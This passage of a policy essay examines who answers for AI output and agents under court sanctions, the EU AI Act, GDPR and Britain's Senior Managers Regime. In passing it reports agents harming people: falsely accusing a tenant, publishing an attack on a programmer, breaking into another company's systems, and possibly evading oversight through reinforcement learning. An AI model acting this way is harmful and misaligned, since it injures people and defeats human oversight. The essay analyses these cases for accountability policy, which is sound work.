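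Some firms appear to have changed their rules. After the *Ayinde* hearing, the law centre's chief executive told his staff to check every citation a barrister gives them. In January 2026 a federal judge in Pennsylvania ordered a lawyer to share his firm's new AI policy with other lawyers as a lesson, Bloomberg Law reported in *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

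A firm can have an AI policy and still do little to check its filings. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The chairman of its AI subcommittee filed a brief containing quotations that did not exist. When someone told him, he removed the quotation marks but did not correct the brief's misstatements about the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and did not penalize the firm.

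Rule-makers are now making explicit what a lawyer's signature already implied. Demir reports that Texas has proposed requiring signers to confirm that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, and that California's state bar has proposed a similar duty to verify. A more explicit promise may make fault easier to prove in court, but it may do less to change behaviour, since students in Skitka's study checked no better when told that they must verify every instruction.

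The missing rate, the share of filings that cite invented cases, would not be hard to estimate. A court could take 1,000 filings at random each year, run every citation through a database and have a person check any that aren't found. A fall in the rate after a series of suspensions would be far better evidence of deterrence than any count of people caught.

### Why courts suit personal liability

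Lawyers can lose the licence they need to earn a living. An employer can reimburse a lawyer's fine but can't serve her suspension. Most people who might sign for an AI agent, such as the clerk at the letting agency, have no licence to lose. Cigna's doctors had licences, but there is no public record of anyone threatening those licences over the batches they signed.

Opposing lawyers also want to find mistakes in a filing and may get paid for doing so. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge awarded nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered a colleague's AI use. An employer who receives a letter about a job applicant has no such reason to investigate, and the applicant may never see the letter. Even in court, the opposing lawyers may not check closely. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026)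 reports that a judge removed lawyers from a case in June 2026 after finding that both sides had used AI.

It is unusually easy to check whether a cited case exists, because court decisions are in the public record. Checking whether the case supports the claim it is cited for requires reading the decision. In 933 of the 2,203 cases in Charlotin's database (42%), someone had cited a real authority for something it did not support.

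Software can help lawyers check citations, but not yet reliably. Demir gave ten AI models passages from court opinions and asked them to choose what a cited case had decided. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, the right answer was missing and the model should have chosen "none". Six ordinary language models, mostly cheap ones, picked a wrong answer in 38% to 86% of those items. When Demir accepted the best one's answer only if a second, specialised model agreed, its wrong citations fell by half.

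Most of what agents write has no equivalent of a citation. For example, only someone who has a tenant's references can check a statement that she forged them. Code with good tests comes closer to having an equivalent.

A court filing also already has a judge involved. Dias, a High Court judge, could dismiss the application, have the citations checked and refer the solicitor's conduct to other judges of the same court without anyone starting a new lawsuit. A person harmed by an agent's letter or a denied claim has to discover the error, find a lawyer and bring a case, which few people will do over a $350 blood test.

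Tax returns and patent applications prepared by an accountant or patent attorney are probably most similar to court filings, because a licensed professional can answer for them and an official may examine them. But no opposing party checks them, and tax authorities audit only a small share of returns, so an error the preparer misses is more likely to go unnoticed than one in a court filing.

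## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires a label on some AI-written text, such as news articles. The requirement doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone holds "editorial responsibility" for publishing it. This exception borrows the editor's role from press law. For AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, other provisions require a human overseer.

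The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. When a newspaper writes articles with ChatGPT, OpenAI is the provider and the newspaper is the deployer.

### A label or an editor

Under Article 50(4), a deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must disclose that AI generated or altered it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what this duty covers. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will probably follow them.

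AI-written text needs a label only if it is published, meaning that a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, and if it conveys knowledge, opinions or facts on a subject that merits public debate. An AI summary of an article about a town council's decision needs a label, as does an AI-written storm warning on a weather service's social media account. No label is needed for novels, most advertisements, private correspondence, a consultant's advice to a client, or a news summary that a chatbot gives to one user.

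Much of what agents write therefore falls outside Article 50(4). The hypothetical letting agency whose agent accused a tenant of forgery would need neither a label nor an editor, because the letter went to a single employer. Private individuals are outside the rule too. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a person who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media in a personal capacity is not a deployer. A hobbyist's agent could presumably publish political news without a label on the same grounds.

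### What counts as review

To leave off the label, a deployer must first show human review or editorial control. Human review means that at least one person who knows the subject deliberately examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks its facts. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief has the authority to approve, change or reject the text based on its substance, and uses that authority in practice.

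Under the guidelines, "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement" does not qualify as human review, and neither do spell-checking, automated review or the mere existence of an editorial policy. One of their examples of inadequate review is a site where a second AI system edits the articles and a human only glances over the grammar. Spending 1.2 seconds on each case, the speed ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors, would not qualify either.

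The exemption also lapses if AI changes the substance after the editor has signed off. If an editor approves an article about a vaccine and an agent then adds new figures, the article needs a label or a second review. One approval of a web page therefore doesn't cover what an agent later writes to keep it up to date.

The demand that reviewers know the subject is stricter than the old German press law, which could hold an editor liable for an article in a language he did not understand. *Il Foglio* planned to use AI on subjects where its staff had no expertise. This would probably not count as human review, but it might still count as editorial control, since the editor could reject any article.

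The proof required is fairly light. A voluntary code of practice, *CoP Transparency of AI generated content* (2026), lets media companies that already follow editorial standards rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a written policy that gives the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility and describes the measures and staff they devote to review. They do not have to document the review of individual texts.

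An authority would therefore struggle to prove that a particular article was published unread. But the staffing information allows a rough check. If a policy lists two reviewers who each work eight hours a day, and the site publishes 600 AI articles a day, each article gets at most 96 seconds, which is too little time to check its facts. If the site publishes 20 a day, each could get 48 minutes, which shows only that proper review was possible.

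### A company as editor

The second condition is that a natural or legal person holds editorial responsibility. A legal person is an organisation, such as a company, that can have its own legal duties. In one of the guidelines' examples, the editor-in-chief controls a newspaper article while the publishing company holds the responsibility. Sweden's responsible editor, by contrast, must be a human being and has both the veto and the liability. Under the Act, the contact details must be public, but they can be those of a company or a job position instead of a named individual, and a website can put them in its terms and conditions.

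This makes it harder for a company to avoid responsibility by naming someone like Mr Hale, the retired clerk who signed for the letting agency's agent. The company itself can be the responsible party, and it usually has more money than any employee. But neither condition requires the responsible company to have assets, so a publisher could give the role to a subsidiary that has none. And when a company fills the role, no individual has to fear losing savings or a licence over a careless approval.

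Under the guidelines, whoever holds editorial responsibility must have "the ultimate legal responsibility" for the publication. National law still decides who is liable for defamation, and this requirement does not give a person defamed by an AI article a new right to sue. Article 50(4) penalises only the missing label. In Italy or Sweden, the responsible editor would remain liable under press law regardless of the company's AI policy. The company would pay the Act's fine, since the guidelines do not treat employees who use AI under its instructions as separate deployers.

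### Why a publisher might prefer the label

A publisher that doesn't want to pay for review can label its articles instead. Suppose a site earns €40 from each AI article and a proper fact-check costs €15. If the label drives away a fifth of the readers, the site loses €8 per article, so labeling is cheaper than checking. If it drives away half, the site loses €20, and checking is cheaper. The exemption therefore encourages review mainly where readers dislike AI text, and that incentive will weaken if they get used to it. Labels also do little to help people whom the articles falsely accuse, even though they warn readers.

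The publisher could also break the law by neither labelling nor checking. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. If the site in the example publishes 1,000 articles a month, its turnover is €480,000 a year and it can be fined at most €14,400. It gains €8,000 a month by leaving off the label, so the fine would cancel less than two months' gains. The threat is much more serious for a large publisher.

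National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, do most of the enforcement. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. The labelling duty has applied only since 2 August 2026, so enforcement has not yet shown how strictly authorities will read "cursory". About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on AI-generated content*. Signing is meant to make compliance easier to demonstrate, and authorities will focus on whether signatories follow the code.

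### Overseers for high-risk systems

The rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, helps keep such a product safe, or is intended for use in one of eight listed areas, which include education, employment and migration.

Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate: understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

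Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. For a recruitment tool, Compliance Kit's practical guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* lists training for the HR staff and an option to override any automatic rejection.

An overseer under the Act has more power than a straw editor, as the Act gives her the means to refuse an output. She also has less to lose, because the Act doesn't make her personally liable for what she misses or require the deployer to publish her name. The provider or the deployer pays any fines. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the Act, identifies accountability as one of three arguments for human oversight, since an AI system cannot be liable. It finds that the Act only partly puts these arguments into practice.

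The Act also sets no minimum time for each decision. A company could train an overseer well, give her full authority, and then send her 1,000 decisions a day. She might argue that she lacks the necessary support, but she would have to make that argument to her own employer. Knowing about automation bias would help her only partly, as it did the students in Skitka's experiments.

### Two people for a face match

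The Act is most specific about systems that use people's faces or bodies to identify them at a distance, for instance by comparing CCTV footage with a list of suspects. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

How much the second person adds depends on whether she works separately. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches and each checker wrongly confirms 20% of those she examines. If their errors are independent, four false matches get past both. Now suppose the second checker sees the first one's verdict and copies it half the time. The first confirms 20 false matches. The second copies ten of those verdicts, examines the other ten matches and wrongly confirms two, so 12 get through. Even if the checkers work separately, more than four will get through, because a lookalike who fools one person is likely to fool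 another.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The people who most need this safeguard may therefore lack it, since a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### The delay until December 2027

The rules for the listed areas were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay was meant to ensure that technical standards and other support were ready before the rules began, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify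 AI rules to boost innovation*.

No authority can therefore have enforced Articles 14 and 26 yet, and nobody knows whether overseers appointed under them will catch much. If agents keep improving at the pace METR measured in November, by December 2027, when the rules apply, they will be able to complete tasks about ten times as long. Overseers who might have to judge several days of expert work today would then have to judge several weeks of it.

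### Agents that need no overseer

Many agents will not need an overseer even then. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. They mention an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. At the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Running a vending machine is not one of the Act's high-risk uses, so a company that repeated the experiment in the EU would not have to appoint an overseer under Article 26.

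The Act does not define "agent", so an agent's duties depend on what it does and for whom. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) sort common agents by the laws they trigger. Under the AI Act, a customer service agent that issues refunds mainly has to meet transparency rules. It becomes high-risk if it also takes part in credit or insurance decisions, while an agent that screens job applications is high-risk from the start. A company that adds one task to an existing agent might therefore need to appoint an overseer. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

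### Whether a person can keep up

Several legal scholars doubt that the overseer's job is possible. According to a 2025 article on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, Article 14 presumes "almost superhuman capacities" in people who must monitor and interpret a system, intervene, and decide when to stop it. Agents make the job even harder because they may take hundreds of small steps before anything visible happens, whereas a scoring system gives its overseer one score per person. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without humans.

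Nannini and colleagues go further, concluding that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, could produce agents that evade oversight. An overseer who sees no sign of a problem is unlikely to use a stop button.

*Human in the loop* (Leiden University, 2026) summarises work by Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden, on public authorities such as tax offices and border guards. Fink is concerned that civil servants who oversee AI can be formally accountable for a decision made with it while lacking the time or understanding to influence that decision, which she calls setting the human up for failure. Some critics call such an overseer a "liability sponge" because she takes blame that would otherwise reach the organisation. The Act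 itself doesn't make her liable, but her employer can still discipline her, and other laws may hold her responsible.

Fink would keep a human involved. She argues that people are poor at checking whether a machine's output is accurate, but good at listening to the person affected. A tax official may not notice that a fraud score is wrong, but she can listen to a taxpayer explain that the suspicious payment was an inheritance. On this view, an organisation should give the overseer a task, defined in advance, that people do well. Phoning the tenant before accusing her of forgery would have protected her better than having someone at the letting agency proofread the letter.

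### Oversight before and after the agent acts

Baum and colleagues argue that their proposal from the first section can satisfy Article 14. Under that proposal, a person writes an agent's rules beforehand and revises them after inspecting its logs. The overseer can monitor the system by comparing its logs with the rules. She can override or stop it because she can change the rules and because the system has built-in limits and triggers that hand control back to her.

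Their approach can reveal harms that checking individual decisions would miss. Suppose a recruitment agent handles 2,000 applications, 400 of them from people with career gaps. It rejects 360 of those 400 (90%) and 1,240 of the other 1,600 (77.5%). An overseer who reads 20 rejections at random will find four or five from people with career gaps, each with a plausible reason for the rejection, and will probably notice nothing. A table of rejection rates would show the difference at once. She could then tell the agent to ignore career gaps, and to stop and ask her if the rates differ by more than five percentage points.

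The proposal also makes her less likely to take the blame for everything. She is at fault if she wrote poor rules or never read the logs. If she wrote the rules and read the logs conscientiously, but the agent ignored her rules, the provider has to answer for the failure. Baum and colleagues add that several parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm, so holding the provider to account does not excuse the overseer.

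They acknowledge that the whole procedure could become "oversight theatre", with well-kept documents that satisfy a regulator and change nothing. A regulator could partly guard against this by asking how often the overseer had changed the rules and what prompted each change. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system also becomes its provider, with heavier duties, and it is unclear whether writing detailed rules for an agent could count as such a modification. Some deployers might therefore prefer to write vague rules.

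The theory is also limited to one person who supervises agents on her own behalf. Baum and colleagues say it would need more work before it applied to an institution, and many deployers under the Act are companies or public bodies. An employee who oversees a company's agent may have to follow rules she did not write and cannot change.

Checking patterns also doesn't protect against a single serious error. The letting agency's rejection rates and response times could have looked normal in the week its agent accused the tenant. Only a rule written in advance, such as one forbidding the agent to accuse anyone of a crime, could have stopped that letter, and only if the agent obeyed it. Baum and colleagues think that current agents probably don't meet their requirements, and conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses until agents do.

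### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, made a more basic objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and argued that people cannot do what most of the policies expect of them. Worse, he thought, the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. Both the agency and the company that sold it the software can answer critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision.

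Whether oversight does this kind of harm depends on what the agency would have done without it. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 500 benefit claims a year, and a new system would wrongly refuse 1,000. An overseer catches 200 of the system's mistakes, which leaves 800. If the agency would have bought the system anyway, the overseer saves 200 people a year from a wrongful refusal. If it bought the system only because having an overseer made the purchase defensible, 300 more people a year lose benefits they are entitled to.

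The AI Act is less open to this criticism than a law that relies on oversight alone. It also requires high-risk systems to meet standards for risk management, data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity, so a provider can't legally make up for a bad system by adding a person. But requiring an overseer could reassure the public more than it should.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should be able to review and reject the agency's case. For an AI agent, the evidence could come from a trial with planted errors. If overseers caught only 30% of them, the agency would have to improve the system or drop the plan, not just promise more training.

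### Token involvement under data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, already deals with people who only appear to decide. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the person has given explicit consent, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. Where consent or a contract is the basis, the person can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

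Under guidance that the European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having an employee click "confirm". The employee's involvement must be meaningful, which requires the authority and competence to change the decision and consideration of all the relevant data. In April 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied similar reasoning to Uber, which had cut off drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic.

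The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related way around the rule in December 2023. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit-rating agency. When she asked for details of the data behind the score, SCHUFA refused to explain its method fully and argued that the bank had made the decision. The German court that referred the case noted that a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a consumer loan.

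The Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody could give the woman an explanation, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Many agents will recommend decisions that somebody else signs. After this judgment, a company that sells such recommendations can't assume that its customer's signature takes it outside Article 22.

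The court did not say how much a bank employee would have to do before the score stopped being decisive. Since a high rate of agreement with the score would not settle that question, national courts will need evidence of how the employee works, such as whether she opened the applicant's file and whether she has ever reversed a recommendation. The GDPR requires companies to be able to show that they comply, so an employer without such records has a weak case.

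Later guidance expresses more scepticism about human oversight in general. In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU's own institutions, warned in a paper against assuming that a human operator makes automated decisions safe. The European Commission and the European Data Protection Board are preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together, according to a note in the Commission's guidelines on Article 50.

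Article 22 covers only decisions about a person, so it excludes many of the harms an agent can cause. The tenant lost her job because her employer believed a letter, which was neither a decision nor a credit score. She could argue that the employer drew strongly on it, but he was free to ask her whether it was true. She would have a simpler claim against the letting agency under the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate, whether or not Mr Hale had signed the letter.

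## Britain's rules for senior managers in finance

In British finance, a named manager is accountable for how she runs her part of a firm. She isn't accountable for each output, as a responsible editor is. The rules that give her this responsibility also let regulators fine or ban her personally, whereas the AI Act sets no such penalties for its human overseers. If a bank's AI agent wrongly rejected a customer's complaint, the regulators would ask the manager how she had made sure that the bank tested and monitored the agent.

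The Senior Managers Regime grew out of the financial crisis. British taxpayers rescued several banks in 2008, but few of the people who ran them lost more than their jobs. At HBOS, one of the largest failures, the regulator fined only one executive. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers could escape blame by saying they hadn't known what was happening or that a committee had made the decision. The regulator had approved these bankers for their posts, but often couldn't show who was in charge of what. Parliament changed the law that year. The new regime began for banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms.

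### Settling in advance who runs what

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the areas she runs. Banks must also draw up a map showing how their managers' statements fit together, which makes it easier to spot an activity that nobody is responsible for.

A regulator must approve a senior manager before she starts. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, looks after the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) looks after customers and markets. The regulators consider whether a candidate is honest and competent, and can interview her. They formally refuse very few people, partly because firms tend to withdraw candidates the regulators doubt. A bank would still find it hard to get approval for someone like Mr Hale, the letting agency's retired clerk.

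A senior manager must take reasonable steps to make her area comply with the rules. To penalise her for a breach by the firm, the regulator has to prove that the breach occurred, that she was responsible for the activity involved, and that she failed to do what someone in her position could reasonably have done to prevent the breach.

Under the 2013 law, if a bank broke a rule in a senior manager's area, she would have been guilty of misconduct unless she satisfied the regulator that she had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The German press law of 1874 similarly presumed an editor guilty. In October 2015, five months before the presumption was due to take effect, the Treasury announced that it would drop it. The Treasury argued that the presumption would be disproportionate for the tens of thousands of smaller firms to which it was about to extend the regime. Banks had also lobbied against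 the presumption, and some lawyers doubted that it was compatible with human rights law. Critics called the change a surrender to the banks, but Andrew Bailey, then head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, said it made little difference to the substance of the regime.

The burden of proof matters when records are missing. Suppose a manager says she asked a supplier for its test results at a meeting, but nobody took minutes and the supplier doesn't remember the request. She would probably lose under the original law, whereas the regulator might lose under the present one. The original law's presumption would have given managers a stronger reason to keep records, but also to turn down risky posts.

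### The TSB migration

The PRA's case against Carlos Abarca shows what "reasonable steps" can mean for a system that other people built. TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, ran on computers belonging to Lloyds, its former owner. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over, TSB decided to move to a version of Sabadell's platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known as SABIS, were to build and run it, using many outside suppliers. Abarca had headed SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB in October 2015 as chief information officer, a role in which he had to supervise SABIS.

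According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023), Abarca's statement of responsibilities covered TSB's information technology and designing and managing the migration. He was also responsible for the relationship with SABIS, and TSB's register of major risks listed him as the owner of the risk that the migration would make its services unstable. Another senior manager shared the duty to comply with the outsourcing rules, but under their division of that duty, Abarca was responsible for SABIS.

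TSB moved its systems over a weekend in April 2018. Customer data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, as did technology in the branches. The problems affected all 550 branches and 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not fully resolve them until December.

Just over two weeks before the move, SABIS had sent TSB a letter saying it was confident that the platform would be ready. Some tests were unfinished. The letter also relied on confirmations from SABIS's own suppliers, some of which had not arrived, and the suppliers had attached caveats. The PRA described these assurances as partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation". In the memo recommending that TSB go ahead, Abarca wrote that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with its letter, without explaining why. The board's papers did not include the letter.

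The PRA faulted him for several omissions:

- He did not get further formal assurance about the unfinished work.
- He did not check whether SABIS had critically assessed what its suppliers told it.
- He did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after a series of smaller launches had run into problems.

These steps concern whether he had good grounds for trusting the people who had read the code, and none would have required him to read it himself.

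Abarca had a real say in the migration and had helped to postpone it from November 2017. The PRA accepted that he believed TSB would not go ahead until it was ready, and did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. The technical faults were mainly in the platform's configuration, capacity and code, and the notice does not establish that better assurances would have revealed them in time. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what a reasonable chief information officer would have done.

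### What Abarca and the bank paid

The PRA set his fine at £116,600, which was 15% of his £777,357 income for the 2017–18 tax year. A 30% discount for settling early reduced it to £81,620, or about five and a half weeks' income, which he paid almost five years after the migration.

TSB paid about 1,000 times Abarca's fine in fines and redress. The two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England, and it paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. Naming Abarca did not relieve the bank of liability, so it had no reason to treat him as a cheap substitute.

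The FCA's rulebook forbids a firm from paying an employee's FCA fine or taking out insurance against one, which rules out the kind of arrangement that German publishers made with their editors. Insurance can cover the cost of a legal defence.

TSB's customers received nothing from Abarca personally. The regime gives regulators someone to penalise, but customers still have to seek compensation from the firm.

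### A short list of fines

There appears to be no complete public count of investigations opened under the regime and closed without action up to 2026. Few penalties are known. The law firm Macfarlanes said in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* that Abarca's fine was the first it knew of for an individual's conduct under the regime. It overlooked the £642,430 fine that regulators gave Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The FCA later decided to ban Staley from senior posts over a misleading letter about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 and set the accompanying fine at about £1.1 million.

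Staley's cases concerned his own conduct, and the old rules could probably have dealt with them. Abarca's case is the more relevant precedent for AI agents because he was held responsible for a system built by others. Denis O'Connor, writing for a legal information service, called the case "relatively rare". Parliament also made it a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, for senior managers to cause a bank to fail through reckless decisions, but nobody appears to have been tried for it.

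Most evidence that conduct has improved comes from the industry's own answers. In the PRA's December 2020 evaluation, about 95% of those surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on behaviour. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation 2025* (2025) reports that respondents recognised the value of making senior managers directly accountable but complained of unnecessary costs. Firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work. A better test would compare rule breaches at banks, which joined the regime in 2016, with those at investment firms, which mostly joined in 2019.

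### Weak enforcement or quiet prevention

The regime looks weak if judged by its fines, which give a manager little incentive to delay a project that the chief executive wants finished. Even if every failure like TSB's led to a fine like Abarca's, a manager on his income would lose less than six weeks' pay. If one failure in ten did, the expected loss would be about four days' pay.

Defenders of the regime can answer that a fine is the smallest part of what a senior manager risks. She needs fresh approval to take a senior post at another firm, and that firm must ask her previous employers for references covering six years. An investigation can still damage her career even if it ends without a fine. Knowing exactly what she is responsible for may also lead her to ask harder questions early, and enforcement figures don't count any disaster she prevents this way.

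The TSB case only partly supports this defence. The bank had a statement of responsibilities, a risk register, a signed attestation and a letter from the supplier, and the migration still failed. The documents made it much easier to establish afterwards who should have done what, but they did not lead anyone to verify the letter. A manager who fears an investigation may collect such letters mainly to protect herself. One failure can't show how often documentation works, because no public notice is issued when it does, but it is a good reason to ask what a document is based on before counting it as a safeguard.

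The case for prior approval is stronger, because it can stop an unsuitable appointment before any harm occurs. The Treasury's 2025 consultation nevertheless proposed reducing the number of posts that need it. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime Consultation Response* restates the aim of cutting the regime's burden by half while keeping individual accountability "robust". If the regime works mainly through approval and paperwork, the effect of the cuts will depend heavily on which requirements are removed.

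### Who answers for a bank's AI

The regulators have not created a separate senior-manager role for AI. The senior manager in charge of an activity, such as complaints, lending or technology, is responsible for the AI used in it. This avoids having an "AI manager" take the blame for systems that other departments chose, but several managers may dispute which of them was responsible for a system.

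In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the regulators were not doing enough about AI, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. In its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), the committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance a senior manager needs about an AI system. In their April replies, the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England all rejected the committee's charge that they were taking a "wait and see" approach and stressed that existing rules already applied, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026).

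The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July, sorts uses of AI into five levels of autonomy. A person acts as operator, collaborator or consultant at the lower levels, and as approver or observer at the higher ones. Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that no respondent wanted to change the regime's model of accountability, and that the review considered it robust at the first three levels. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) reports that at the higher levels, opaque systems may make it harder to tell who was responsible and whether anyone had meaningful control. The review therefore favoured clearer guidance on reasonable steps.

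That guidance has developed slowly. In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices. David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that it did little to clarify what regulators expect. In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for firms that use AI agents. Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if a supplier built the agent. Firms must show that they understand how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls would work in real time and under stress.

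A bank may buy an agent from a software company that relies on another company's model, a supply chain much like TSB's. The Abarca case suggests that the responsible senior manager would need to know which tests the supplier had finished, what they showed, and whether it had checked the underlying model. A letter saying that the agent is expected to perform well would not be enough. The PRA wrote in its notice that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities".

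Her duty would continue after the launch. Suppose the agent decides 2,000 complaints a day, and staff re-examine a random 400 each month. They find eight wrong decisions in March and 24 in April, after the supplier has updated the model, so the estimated error rate has risen from 2% to 6%. If she lets the agent run for another 30 days, it will make about 2,400 more wrong decisions than at the old rate. The regulator could fault her for ignoring the April result without having to show that she had seen any of those decisions.

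This duty is more realistic than reading 2,000 decisions a day, and it gives her a reason to arrange the kind of sampling that Cigna's scorecards lacked. Sampling, like the log reviews that Baum and colleagues propose, would probably miss a single ruinous payment, so she would also have to limit what the agent can do without approval.

### A wider proposal that lost its force

In July 2022, a British government policy paper proposed six principles for regulators to apply to AI in every sector. One principle was that responsibility for AI must always rest with an identified or identifiable legal person. That person could be a company, so the principle would not have required anyone to name a human being.

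The white paper of March 2023 reduced the six principles to five and absorbed this one into a broader principle of "accountability and governance", under which there should be clear lines of accountability over an AI system's life. The government left existing regulators to apply the principles, without a new legal duty. Addleshaw Goddard notes that in January 2026 the UK still had no AI-specific regulation of the kind found elsewhere. A bank must therefore name a manager who is responsible for its complaints agent, while a letting agency that uses the same model does not have to name anyone.

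General-purpose AI companies can offer information and comparisons without a financial licence, and the FCA's *Mills Review* warns that this could lead to uneven accountability. Whether a company needs authorisation depends on what its product does, so an AI company whose agent arranges loans may need it even if it calls itself a technology provider. It would then need its own approved senior managers.

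### Without a licensing regulator

A law for other businesses could borrow several parts of the regime. It could require a company to record the most senior person who actually controls the use of each agent. The letting agency would then have to name the director who bought the agent and could switch it off, rather than Mr Hale. A court could later check who had made those decisions and, as under Swedish press law, hold the owner liable for a sham appointment. The duty to take reasonable steps would also work for other businesses, since judges already decide whether people have been careless.

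British health and safety law shows that personal liability does not depend on prior approval. Most employers need no licence to operate, but a director or manager commits an offence if the company breaks safety law with her consent or through her neglect. However, safety inspectors can enter a workplace and demand documents. The PRA could likewise obtain TSB's internal papers and reconstruct what Abarca knew. By contrast, a tenant who loses her job over a false letter would have to persuade a court to order disclosure.

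The threat to a manager's career would be the hardest part of these rules to reproduce outside finance. A letting agent fined by a court for neglect can usually take the same job elsewhere the following week, because no regulator has to approve the appointment. Courts can disqualify company directors, which would cover some of these people but not managers who never sat on a board. Licensing everyone who runs an AI agent would close this gap, but it would be very expensive for small firms and make little sense for an agent that books meeting rooms. Where an AI agent can deny someone a home, a job or medical care, a public register of responsible managers and an inspector with power to demand test records would provide much of what the PRA had in the TSB case.

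## Agents that no one answered for

The British regulators could identify TSB and Carlos Abarca as the parties responsible. But when an AI agent published an attack on a programmer in February 2026, the programmer had no way of finding out who was running the agent. Five months later, agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. OpenAI soon admitted the agents were its own, but no individual appears to have answered for them in public.

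### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. His *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) explains that AI tools had been flooding such projects with poor code. Matplotlib therefore required a human who understood the change to vouch for any new contribution.

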